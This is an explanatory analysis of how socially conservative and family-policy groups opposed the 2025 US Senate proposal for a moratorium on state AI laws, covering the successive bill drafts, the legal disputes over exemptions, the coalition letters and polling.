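# Social and family-policy conservatives against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

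## The moratorium and the conservative groups that opposed it

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Socially conservative and family-policy groups, including the Institute for Family Studies, had opposed the provision, mainly because they expected it to block state laws that protect children online.

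The moratorium began in the House of Representatives in May 2025 as a few pages of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. By then, states had moved well ahead of Congress in regulating AI. Illinois had barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and a Utah law with a Republican sponsor required businesses to tell customers, in some circumstances, that they were dealing with generative AI. Haykel (2025) judged in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the moratorium would probably void both laws.

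### Preemption and budget reconciliation

Preemption is the legal term for federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Congress often preempts state laws by replacing them with a national standard or by restricting one narrow activity, as when it stopped states from taxing internet access. The moratorium did neither. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, describes it as a pause in state authority that would have had the same practical effect as broad preemption, with no federal protections in exchange.

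The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Ending debate on an ordinary bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets certain budget measures pass by simple majority, so a moratorium in a reconciliation bill could pass without Democratic votes.

In return, the Senate limits what such a bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision that is not really about the budget. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, and overriding an adverse ruling normally takes 60 votes (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025). A provision that affects spending still breaks the rule if that effect is incidental to its policy purpose. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised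 against a minimum-wage increase on this ground, even though official estimates showed that it would have a large effect on the federal budget.

LawAI, a legal research institute, used that precedent to argue that the House moratorium was vulnerable to challenge. The House had attached it to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems, but the department could buy software without a ten-year freeze on state regulation. Most of the Senate's redrafting was meant to fix this weakness.

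### The House version: a direct ban

The U.S. House of Representatives passed *HR 1* on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have covered existing laws and any that states passed later.

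The term "automated decision system" broadened the ban the most. It meant any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Haykel thought the definitions were loose enough to cover social media algorithms, which put state laws on children's use of social media in doubt, along with laws on chatbots.

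The House exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to help the deployment of AI, for instance by speeding up permits. It also exempted requirements under federal law and under generally applicable laws, meaning laws that cover conduct whether or not AI is used, provided that they treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. These conditions were carelessly joined by "and", so on a literal reading an ordinary consumer-protection statute would have had to help the deployment of AI as well as treat it the same way as comparable systems. Few people read it that way. Haykel treated the conditions as separate exemptions, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium, said that states could still apply laws against fraud and deception that did not single out AI.

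A separate exception in the House text kept the ban from applying to any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". Republicans added these words shortly before passage. A spokesperson for the House Energy and Commerce Committee told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that the change followed talks with consumer-protection groups and dealt with the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. Because the exception applied provision by provision, a state could have prosecuted a person under the criminal part of an AI statute while the ban blocked the civil part, such as a duty on a chatbot company to warn its users or a parent's right to sue.

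A state had no means of refusing the House version. It offered states no money and threatened none. It simply made their laws unenforceable.

### The Senate Commerce version: a condition on broadband money

On 5 June Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that wrote the moratorium into the statute governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. BEAD is a $42.45 billion federal fund for building internet networks in places that lack them. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) includes the full text, which added $500 million to the fund, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and cut off further BEAD money to any state that broke the ten-year ban.

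Cruz kept the House's description of the forbidden laws almost word for word but changed the exemptions. Generally applicable laws no longer had to treat AI in the same manner as comparable systems to be exempt, which was slightly better for the states. The text now gave "a body of common law" as the example of such laws. Cruz also removed the exception for criminal penalties. The Center for American Progress said this put at risk laws such as a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

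Cruz presented the measure as a funding condition, but the text of 5 June applied the ban to every "eligible entity", the BEAD statute's term for a state, and did not limit it to states that took the new money. A state that turned down the $500 million would still have been under the ban, and ignoring it would have put the state's existing broadband grant at risk.

A revision on 25 June renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and confined it to states that had BEAD money committed to them after the bill became law. States could now, in principle, decline, and the argument turned to what declining would cost them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a release from Cruz's side, the bill created a "new, optional $500 million state AI program", so a state that declined would lose only its share of that sum.

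Opponents replied that the entire $42.45 billion was at stake. The Center for American Progress set out the reasoning in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The revised text withheld money available under "this section", which was the whole BEAD statute. Every state, including those that wanted none of the new money, would have had to certify compliance in its regular reports. The agency in charge of BEAD would also have gained the power to take back money from states that did not comply. That power mattered because the agency had committed the original money to the states but had released very little of it.

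In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as an example. The state had a $317 million allocation and had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build its networks. On Cantwell's reading, Utah would have had to certify that it was not enforcing its AI laws before it could commit the money. The new $500 million amounted to 1.2 per cent of the original fund, and it would have given the federal government control over the rest.

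Cantwell and the Center for American Progress both opposed the provision, though the Center acknowledged that another draft, on 27 June, dealt with nearly all of the problems it had listed. But the concern was not only partisan. On 30 June, LawAI (2025) still held that a court would most likely apply the moratorium to all $42.45 billion, while allowing that this was not certain and that an amendment could fix it. Cruz's committee had announced that the parliamentarian found the provision compliant with the Byrd rule, but LawAI saw no sign that the parliamentarian had ruled on this defect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the scheme, made Cruz's position harder to defend by writing that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which it could do only if every state complied. Cruz may well have intended a small voluntary programme, but his drafts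 did not reliably create one.

### The Cruz–Blackburn version: five years and a burden test

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the moratorium since May, citing her state's law against AI imitations of artists' voices and images. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that the amendment cut the ban from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million. Cruz again said that states refusing the ban would give up only that money. Cantwell maintained that Lutnick could still force states to accept the terms, because he had to approve their broadband plans.

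The amendment listed examples of the generally applicable state laws that would survive. The list, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, covered laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights in a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To be exempt, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, but the quoted clause did not specify how much burden was too much.

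The main legal question about the deal became whether that qualification cancelled the listed exemptions. In *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that it probably did. A comma separates the burden test from the items before it, which suggests that the test applies to all of them. A law aimed at AI copies of singers falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate nearly by definition. They also expected companies to be able to sue states directly, which would have led to years of litigation over what the test meant.

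Supporters of the deal disagreed. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the list only spelled out what the earlier drafts already allowed, and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not answer the grammatical point, and Arnold and Bullock have the better argument about the wording.

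It is less clear whether the amendment restored the exception for criminal laws. The exemption clause quoted in Cantwell's release contains no such exception, and the release lists criminal laws against non-consensual intimate images among those in danger. But its passage on political deepfakes describes only laws without criminal penalties as unenforceable, which implies that criminal ones would stand. Arnold and Bullock list even minor rewordings but mention no new criminal exception, so there probably was none. The question soon lost its practical importance because Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, and the Senate struck out the whole section.

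### The groups

Several kinds of conservative organisation fought the moratorium on behalf of families. One, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) in Charlottesville, Virginia, does research and commissions polls. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) describes the institute as nonpartisan and its purpose as strengthening marriage, family life and the wellbeing of children. The label is fair with respect to party, but the institute's emphasis on marriage places it close to social conservatives. Michael Toscano, a senior fellow, runs its Family First Technology Initiative, which works on technology policy from the standpoint of parents and children.

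American Principles Project (APP) lobbies on issues such as pornography and transgender policy, and spends money in elections to support candidates it regards as pro-family. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) began in 1962 as Operation Yorkville, a religious campaign against obscenity. It became Morality in Media later that decade, and now presses technology companies and legislators over pornography, trafficking and the sexual abuse of children online.

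The Family Research Council is an evangelical Christian lobby in Washington, best known for its work on abortion, marriage and religious liberty. The family policy councils, such as the Center for Arizona Policy, pursue much the same agenda in state capitals. The moratorium affected the councils directly because they do most of their work in state legislatures.

Populist allies of President Trump also opposed the moratorium, and press coverage often did not distinguish them from the family groups. Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House chief strategist, reaches a large audience through his *War Room* programme. Mike Davis, a lawyer and former Senate aide, founded the Article III Project, which campaigns for Trump's judicial nominees. Both men talked about children, but they were more concerned about the power of the big technology companies, and neither leads a family-policy organisation.

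Many other conservatives wanted the moratorium to pass. Cruz's committee published endorsements from Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform and the Club for Growth, which campaign for lower taxes and lighter regulation. It also published one from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who called the moratorium "a pragmatic compromise". They all argued that a patchwork of state rules would crush small companies and slow the country in its competition with China. The Club for Growth said that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". But the moratorium treated those states the same as Utah and Tennessee, where Republicans had written their own AI laws.

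## What the groups said, and whether the moratorium would have blocked child protections

Conservative family groups began objecting within a week of the House vote. On 27 May, Melissa Henson of the Parents Television and Media Council, which campaigns over what children see on screen, called the moratorium a "Big Tech handout" in *U.S. Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium Provision in Budget Bill* (2025). The council cited chatbots already in use: a Meta chatbot that could hold sexually explicit conversations with children, and the Character.AI chatbots over which families had sued. Better-known groups took up the argument in the second half of June, as the Senate vote approached.

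### The child-protection argument

In a Newsweek op-ed on 17 June, *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025), Michael Toscano and Jared Hayden of IFS reminded their own party that voters angry about smartphones and social media had helped return Trump to office. They argued that Republicans were now so eager to beat China that they were again deferring to technology companies and "failing to protect children and families from predatory uses of emerging technology". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of the large technology companies, included the op-ed in a roundup of conservative objections, quoting its underlying principle that innovation "should never come at the expense of the family or the human person".

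A day later, the Family Research Council made its case in its news outlet, The Washington Stand, with *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025). Arielle Del Turco, who directs the council's Center for Religious Liberty, called the provision "completely unjustifiable" and said states should be able to respond to the dangers that chatbots and image generators pose to children. The article described the deaths by suicide of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Elijah Heacock, 16, was blackmailed by someone who had used software to turn ordinary photographs into nude ones.

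On 24 June Haley McNamara of NCOSE called the moratorium "a Trojan horse" in *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill* (2025). The statement listed harms that NCOSE expected to become more common: apps that remove clothes from photographs of women, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, and traffickers using AI to groom and extort children.

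These statements all explain why children need protection from AI, but they give little detail about which state laws the moratorium would have stopped. On 25 June, Toscano and Grant Bailey made claims specific enough to check against the moratorium's text. In *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, they wrote that it would block a Utah law on advertising by mental-health chatbots, bar several laws that make AI companions disclose that they are not human, and "sweep away" many bans on pornographic deepfakes, including deepfakes of children.

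### Federalism, work and distrust of technology companies

The groups combined the child-protection argument with separate ones, including federalism. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, told the Family Research Council's president, Tony Perkins, that Congress was too slow to regulate AI and that the states should remain "50 laboratories of democracy". NCOSE developed the idea in an undated article, *A Trojan Horse in Congress*, arguing that if Congress wants ten years to learn how to regulate AI, it will learn most by letting fifty states try. Many conservatives disliked the federalism argument because it supports a Californian rule on hiring software as much as a Utah rule on chatbots.

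IFS itself cared less about state authority in principle. Its letter to Trump that December, published as *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), asked for a strong federal standard on child safety. According to the accompanying article, the institute objected to preemption without one. But the letter also said the standard should leave states free to deal with future threats.

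Toscano and Hayden argued in Compact, a political magazine, on 29 June that AI was already reducing entry-level office work, so young people did not want Congress "tying states' hands". They noted that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27, an age when people look for a spouse and think about children, was at its highest in more than a decade, excluding the pandemic. The worry is reasonable, but the article names no state law that would have saved an entry-level job, so it is hard to see what the moratorium would have changed.

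The groups expressed distrust of technology companies in nearly everything they wrote, and their main example was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Compact and NCOSE both presented it as a precedent in which Congress protected a young industry that then became enormous and kept the protection. They are right that the protection has lasted, but the legal comparison is looser. Section 230 bars many ordinary lawsuits, whereas the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, though its last version made that exemption conditional.

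Populists shared this distrust for a different reason. Mike Davis told Steve Bannon's audience that the moratorium would give technology companies "the green light to censor conservatives", Axios (2025) reported on 24 June. Davis had in mind Florida and Texas laws on how platforms treat political speech, which do not address chatbots or deepfakes.

### American Principles Project

APP is an exception, because no statement of its own against the moratorium from before 1 July 2025 has been found. One possible reason is that Jon Schweppe, who speaks for APP on technology, spent much of 2025 as a senior adviser at the Federal Trade Commission before returning to APP (Weingarten, 2026, *People — ‘Project 2025’ contributor steps away from FTC*). APP also did not sign the December 2025 letter to Trump, though IFS, NCOSE and the Center for Arizona Policy did.

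The clear evidence of APP's position dates from 2026. In March it joined IFS, NCOSE and the Heritage Foundation in the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition that planned to spend at least eight figures that year on advocacy for AI safeguards, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). By then the White House had proposed a federal framework that would override many state laws. In April Schweppe told the Daily Signal that pro-family groups could support the framework if it included age verification and protected children from chatbots. "We just have to make deals," he said (Mitchell, 2026, *‘The Framework Is Everything’*). APP was therefore willing in 2026 to accept preemption in exchange for federal protections. The moratorium offered no such protections, so APP may well have disliked it, but that is an inference.

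### The three kinds of law, tested against the text

The table gives the most likely result for each kind of law that IFS named. It separates deepfake laws that single out AI from those that cover images regardless of how they were made, because the moratorium treated them differently. The two Senate columns apply to a state bound by the funding condition.

| State law | House version | Senate Commerce version | Cruz–Blackburn version |
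|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's rules for mental-health chatbots | Blocked | Blocked | Left to the courts, probably blocked |
| Rules that AI companions disclose they are not human | Blocked | Blocked | Left to the courts |
| Deepfake bans that single out AI | Criminal part exempt, civil part blocked | Left to the courts | Left to the courts; bans on child abuse images probably exempt |
| Deepfake bans that cover images however made | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |

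IFS was right that the moratorium would have blocked Utah's H.B. 452, which has been in force since May 2025. The law applies only to mental-health chatbots, so it is not generally applicable. It carries civil fines, so the House exception for criminal penalties would not have helped. Toscano and Bailey slightly overstated what the law does, however. They wrote that it bars chatbots from soliciting users with advertisements, but a chatbot may advertise a product if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The law's stricter ban is on using what a person has typed to choose which advertisements to show.

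The moratorium would have blocked the companion rules for the same reason. In May 2025, New York had passed the first law specifically for AI companions. It requires a company to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Like the Utah law, it covers only AI and carries civil penalties. IFS's phrase "several laws nationwide" overstates the number of such laws in June 2025, unless one counts the broader disclosure rules for business chatbots in states such as Maine and Utah.

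The institute's claim about deepfakes was too broad. Many state laws against sexual images of children, or against sharing intimate images without consent, cover any digitally made picture. Every version of the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws like these, subject in the last version to the burden test. The House exception for criminal penalties would also have preserved the criminal parts of statutes that single out AI.

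Cruz's draft of 5 June made the institute's claim much more plausible, because it dropped that exception. A court would then have had to decide whether a ban on using AI to make such images regulates AI systems or only the people who misuse them. A state would have had a respectable argument that it regulates people. Publishing intimate deepfakes without consent would still have been a federal crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had signed in May 2025. "Sweep away" overstates the threat to the deepfake laws that single out AI, but Toscano and Bailey describe the laws in their next sentence as "at high-risk of nullification", which is fair.

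The Washington Stand quoted the House text and wrote that it would leave prosecutors helpless against AI-generated child pornography, but that text expressly exempted criminal provisions. The complaint fit Cruz's draft better. Of the harms on NCOSE's list, grooming and extortion are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, and no version of the moratorium would have affected those laws. But a state would usually need a law about AI to hold the developer of a "nudifying" app responsible or to require a chatbot company to keep sexual role-play away from minors, and the moratorium was aimed at such laws.

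States would have faced some risk even with a good argument that their laws were exempt. Skrmetti's office would have had to defend Tennessee's laws in court. On 27 June, after Cruz had revised the text to address concerns about consumer protection, Skrmetti wrote that its broad definitions still created "too much risk for existing Tennessee laws", in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

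### The burden test applied to Utah's law

The Cruz–Blackburn amendment seemed to respond directly to the family groups by listing child protection among the exempt subjects, but it exempted only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition would have been hard to apply, as Utah's chatbot law shows.

H.B. 452 plainly regulates an AI system, so Utah would first have needed to place it in one of the exempt categories. Child online safety is a poor fit because the law protects users of every age. The category for unfair or deceptive practices fits better, because a chatbot that passes off an advertisement as advice deceives its user, and Utah's consumer-protection agency enforces the law.

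The company would then have objected that the law is not generally applicable, since it covers only chatbots. Utah could have replied that the amendment lists deceptive-practices laws as examples of generally applicable laws, so any law of that kind automatically qualifies. The company would have answered that a deceptive-practices law must still be generally applicable to qualify, and both readings are arguable.

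If Utah had won that point, it would next have had to show that the burden was not "undue". Labelling an advertisement costs almost nothing. The ban on using a person's messages to select advertisements costs more because it removes a source of income, but a judge could easily find that cost justified when the messages come from people in distress.

"Disproportionate" is harder to interpret, because the amendment did not specify what to compare the burden with. Utah would probably win if a judge weighed the burden against the harm that the law prevents, but would probably lose if the judge compared the burden on chatbots with the burden on other software, because H.B. 452 places none on other software. Utah might have pointed to human therapists, whose professional rules also restrict how they use what patients tell them in confidence, but the amendment did not require a judge to make that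 comparison.

Because the two adjectives are joined by "or", the company could defeat Utah's law by winning on either one. That makes the test harder for any law written for AI to pass. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the deal worse for the public than the ten-year ban. That is doubtful for child protection. A ban on AI-generated child abuse images had a much better chance of surviving under an amendment that mentioned the subject than under a draft that didn't, since few judges would call the burden on making such images undue.

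The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, argued in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats that the amendment would subject even long-standing common law to the burden test. This mattered to families because Setzer's mother had sued Character.AI for negligence and defective design, which are common-law claims. But negligence law applies to carmakers as well as chatbot makers, so a company would have struggled to show that the law burdened AI disproportionately. The more likely effect was an extra round of litigation before a family's case could proceed.

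### The supporters' case

Supporters of the moratorium replied that ordinary law would still protect children. Utah could use its general consumer-protection statute against a chatbot that disguised its advertisements, and parents could sue for negligence. This is a good answer for the worst cases, after the harm has happened, but a weaker one for prevention. Under a general statute, the state must prove that a particular practice misled people, while H.B. 452 specifies in advance what companies may not do. General statutes also probably don't require a companion chatbot to remind a teenager every three hours that it is a machine.

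Their argument for a moratorium came largely from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had proposed a "learning period" for AI in 2024. In testimony to a House committee on 21 May 2025, he argued that states were creating conflicting definitions, compliance requirements and threats of liability, and that small developers would suffer most because they could least afford the lawyers. His original proposal, as quoted in a Tech Policy Press article, would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators. A rule about advertisements in therapy apps is very different from such a regulator, and the same article argued for a much narrower moratorium than the bill's.

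Republican senators found competition with China the hardest argument to resist. After the vote, James Erwin of Digital Liberty, a project of Americans for Tax Reform, wrote in *The Senate misses its moment on AI* that the United States was winning the race "just barely", and urged Congress to try again in its next reconciliation bill. The family groups did not dispute the goal. "I just think we have different prescriptions," Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told AP, in *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. The groups have the better argument about the laws that IFS named, because those laws govern how companies present a finished product to the public. It is difficult to see how a disclosure at the start of a conversation would delay the training of a more capable model. Supporters of the moratorium had a stronger case against laws that regulate the development of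 models, but they chose a provision that covered both kinds of law.

Vice President JD Vance said in June, "I don't want California's progressive regulations to control artificial intelligence," though he agreed that Tennessee's musicians deserved protection. His concern is valid because California's market is so large that a company may find it cheaper to follow the state's rules everywhere than to build a separate product for California.

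By late June, however, the moratorium was a poor remedy. Toscano and Hayden, borrowing a point from Heritage scholars, wrote in Compact that a condition on broadband money would put the most pressure on poorer Republican states and leave California and New York free to keep regulating. Cruz's assurances strengthened their argument. He maintained that a state that refused the condition would lose only its share of $500 million. If so, California could afford to refuse and keep its laws.

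The remaining issue is the burden of fifty different regimes, and estimates of its size varied. Thierer described a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws" in a comment reproduced in the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*, but most of these were bills that legislators had introduced but not passed. *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025), which opposed the moratorium, put the number of enacted laws at risk in the hundreds. The Washington Stand estimated 75 laws in 26 states.

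NCOSE answered that telemedicine and ride-sharing thrive even though state rules differ. Telemedicine is an awkward example, because doctors generally need a licence in each state where they treat patients, and many consider this a serious obstacle. A better reply is that states can have different laws that don't conflict. If ten states require an AI companion to disclose that it is not human, a company can satisfy all ten with one notice that meets the strictest requirement. Laws conflict when one state requires what another forbids, or when states define the same product so differently that a company cannot tell which rules apply.

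IFS took up the question in 2026 with *Patchwork or Consensus*, a study of the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Enacted laws are the right ones to study, since companies do not have to comply with bills that failed. But comparing statutes can show only how far their requirements agree, not what compliance costs a small developer or how differently fifty attorneys general and their courts will read similar words. Later laws could also either copy the earlier ones or depart from them, and in June 2026 ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

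## Who signed the coalition letters, and what the polls found

IFS, NCOSE and a few smaller conservative groups also signed two joint letters to Congress in the last days before the Senate vote. Each letter had more than 130 signatories. Conservatives led neither letter, and most of the other signatories were child-safety charities, unions, and consumer or civil rights groups.

### The letter of 27 June

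The first letter began as a protest to the House. On 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill, Common Sense Media (2025) announced that 77 organisations had asked congressional leaders to reject the moratorium. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies on children's online safety. It led the letter with three other groups: Encode, which works on AI policy; Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children; and the Young People's Alliance. By 27 June the four groups had rewritten the letter and collected 141 signatures, including their own.

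They asked Congress to strike the moratorium, arguing that it would remove state protections for families while federal law offered no replacement. Their examples of harm were AI companions that encourage self-harm, recommendation systems that show children videos about eating disorders, and sexual deepfakes in schools. They cited a survey in which 15 per cent of high-school students knew a classmate who had been a victim of AI-generated sexual images. The share of students who are victims may be smaller, since hundreds of students at one school may have the same classmate in mind.

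The signatories took a narrower position than Cantwell on the broadband money. They accepted that the latest draft applied only to states that took some of the new $500 million, but warned that such a state could lose its original BEAD grant if it broke the ban. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the moratorium would "wipe out virtually all existing and future state AI laws", because by their own reading a state could keep its laws by refusing the new money.

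Encode AI (2025) reported on 28 June that Senator Blackburn had shared the letter publicly, repeated the point about high-school students, and said of the signatories, "We must stand with them." She agreed to the compromise with Cruz the next day.

### The letter of 30 June

The coalition had about a day to respond to the Cruz–Blackburn amendment. Americans for Responsible Innovation replaced Fairplay as one of the four leaders, and the new letter had 134 names. The leaders had no part in the compromise, and Common Sense Media (2025) complained that the senators had written the new language without its input.

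The signatories focused on the burden test. Like Arnold and Bullock, they objected that laws written for AI "burden AI systems by design". They added that even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had wanted to protect, would probably fail the test.

Like Toscano and Hayden in Compact, they expected richer states to refuse the money and keep their laws. Divided equally among fifty states, $500 million is only $10 million each. The shorter term of five years did not reassure them either, since "temporary" federal moratoria can become permanent. They gave no example, but in 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

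Senators would have heard a great deal of opposition even if no conservative family group had signed a letter. In May, Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) announced a letter from more than 140 organisations, and in June Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported another from more than 50. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), which led the second letter, wrote again on 30 June to warn senators that it would include their votes on the amendment in its ratings. On the other side, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a letter in which business associations backed the full ten-year moratorium.

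### The conservative signatories

Five of the 141 names on the first letter (3.5 per cent) belong to clearly socially conservative organisations. They are IFS, NCOSE, two family policy councils (the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council), and the Center for Family and Human Rights (C-Fam), which lobbies against abortion at the United Nations. All but the Minnesota council also signed the second letter, making up 3 per cent of its names.

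The conservative share rises to 19 per cent of the first letter's signatories and 14 per cent of the second's if the Digital Childhood Alliance and all its members count as conservative. The alliance, which signed both letters, formed in February 2025 to campaign for laws that give parents more control over what children download from app stores. Its *Over 50 Child Advocacy Groups Unite to Demand App Store Accountability* (2025) lists IFS, NCOSE, APP and the Heritage Foundation as members, along with many anti-trafficking charities and Christian ministries. Twenty-three of those members signed the first letter in their own names, and sixteen signed the second. The higher shares are surely too high, because many of the charities have no obvious politics.

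The conservative signatories mattered more because of who signed alongside them than because of their number. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and the American Federation of Teachers signed both letters, and Greenpeace USA signed the second. A Republican senator would have found a list made up only of such groups easier to dismiss than one that also included the Center for Arizona Policy and Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House.

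APP signed neither letter, nor any other known letter against the moratorium. It belonged to the Digital Childhood Alliance, but it had joined to support app-store bills months before the moratorium existed, so that membership is weak evidence of its view of the moratorium. Its membership in the Alliance for a Better Future in 2026 is stronger evidence. Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, confirmed that membership. Axios reported that Heritage belonged to the alliance, but a correction to Mitchell's article states that it does not.

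Anthony Zagotta, president of the similarly named Center for American Principles, took the opposite side from APP. He was one of more than 40 signatories of Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws. Most of the others represented free-market or industry groups, but one ran Stop Child Predators, so child-safety campaigners were not unanimous either.

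A signature shows that an organisation was willing to put its name to a text, but not that it helped write the text, called a senator or agreed with every line. C-Fam, for example, may have no settled opinion on protections for whistleblowers in AI companies, which the first letter also defended. A missing signature is even weaker evidence of an organisation's position. Fairplay helped lead the first letter and did not sign the second, though nothing suggests that it had changed its mind. In July 2025 NCOSE helped lead another letter, against any revival of the moratorium, and IFS did not sign it despite campaigning on the issue for the rest of the year.

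### Faith leaders and the later letters

Logos & Sofia (2025), a working group of faith leaders on technology policy, had written to Congress separately on 23 June. The group argued that the people closest to a community are often best placed to judge what it needs, and that the moratorium would therefore silence congregations and local lawmakers as well as state governments. It called tying broadband money to the moratorium "coercion", because rural areas need internet access whatever their state decides about AI. It supported a strong federal framework for children and workers, as long as states could go further.

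The most prominent conservative signatory was Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Other signatories included an imam at Duke University, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the head of the Center for Public Justice, a Christian policy organisation. The letter is better evidence of broad religious unease than of social conservatism. But two days later the Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the moratorium, quoted it under the heading "Religious leaders hate it" in a roundup of conservative objections.

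In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. A coalition called Word & Wisdom responded with a letter from 43 faith leaders (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*). The signatories again included representatives of the National Association of Evangelicals and Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

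The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) had a more central role in the letter of 5 December 2025, which urged President Trump not to sign an executive order penalising states for regulating AI. IFS published the letter and heads its list of 22 signatories. Four of them (18 per cent) are socially conservative groups: IFS, NCOSE, the Center for Arizona Policy and Kansas Family Voice. That is about five times such groups' share of the first June letter, although Common Sense Media, Encode and Fairplay signed too. The signatories said they had spent six months organising against the moratorium and its successor, and cited IFS's polling as proof that the public agreed with them.

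By September 2026 the partnership had spread beyond child safety. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), IFS joined Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others in calling for binding federal safety standards for the most advanced AI systems. The signatories described the risks from those systems as catastrophic and plausibly existential, and asked Congress to let states add stricter rules.

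### The polls before the vote

Two of the groups that signed the letters also commissioned polls before the Senate voted. On 18 June, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024, in a poll for the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". IFS reported a week later, six days before the vote, that 55 per cent were opposed, 18 per cent were in favour and 27 per cent were unsure.

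For a simple random sample, the 55 per cent figure has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 763), or about 3.5 percentage points, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The margin on the 37-point gap between opponents and supporters is about 5.5 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because YouGov recruits from a panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the population, but sampling error could not have produced a gap of that size.

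The results for smaller groups are less reliable. IFS reported that in its June poll, voters aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by more than 7 to 1. In its November poll, the same age group opposed preemption by 61 per cent to 22, which is less than 3 to 1. The June ratio probably depended on a very small number of young supporters, although young people may have changed their minds.

IFS has also given two sizes for the June sample. The original article gives 763 voters, while *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) gives 1,000. Perhaps YouGov interviewed 1,000 adults and IFS reported only those who had voted, but neither publication explains the difference.

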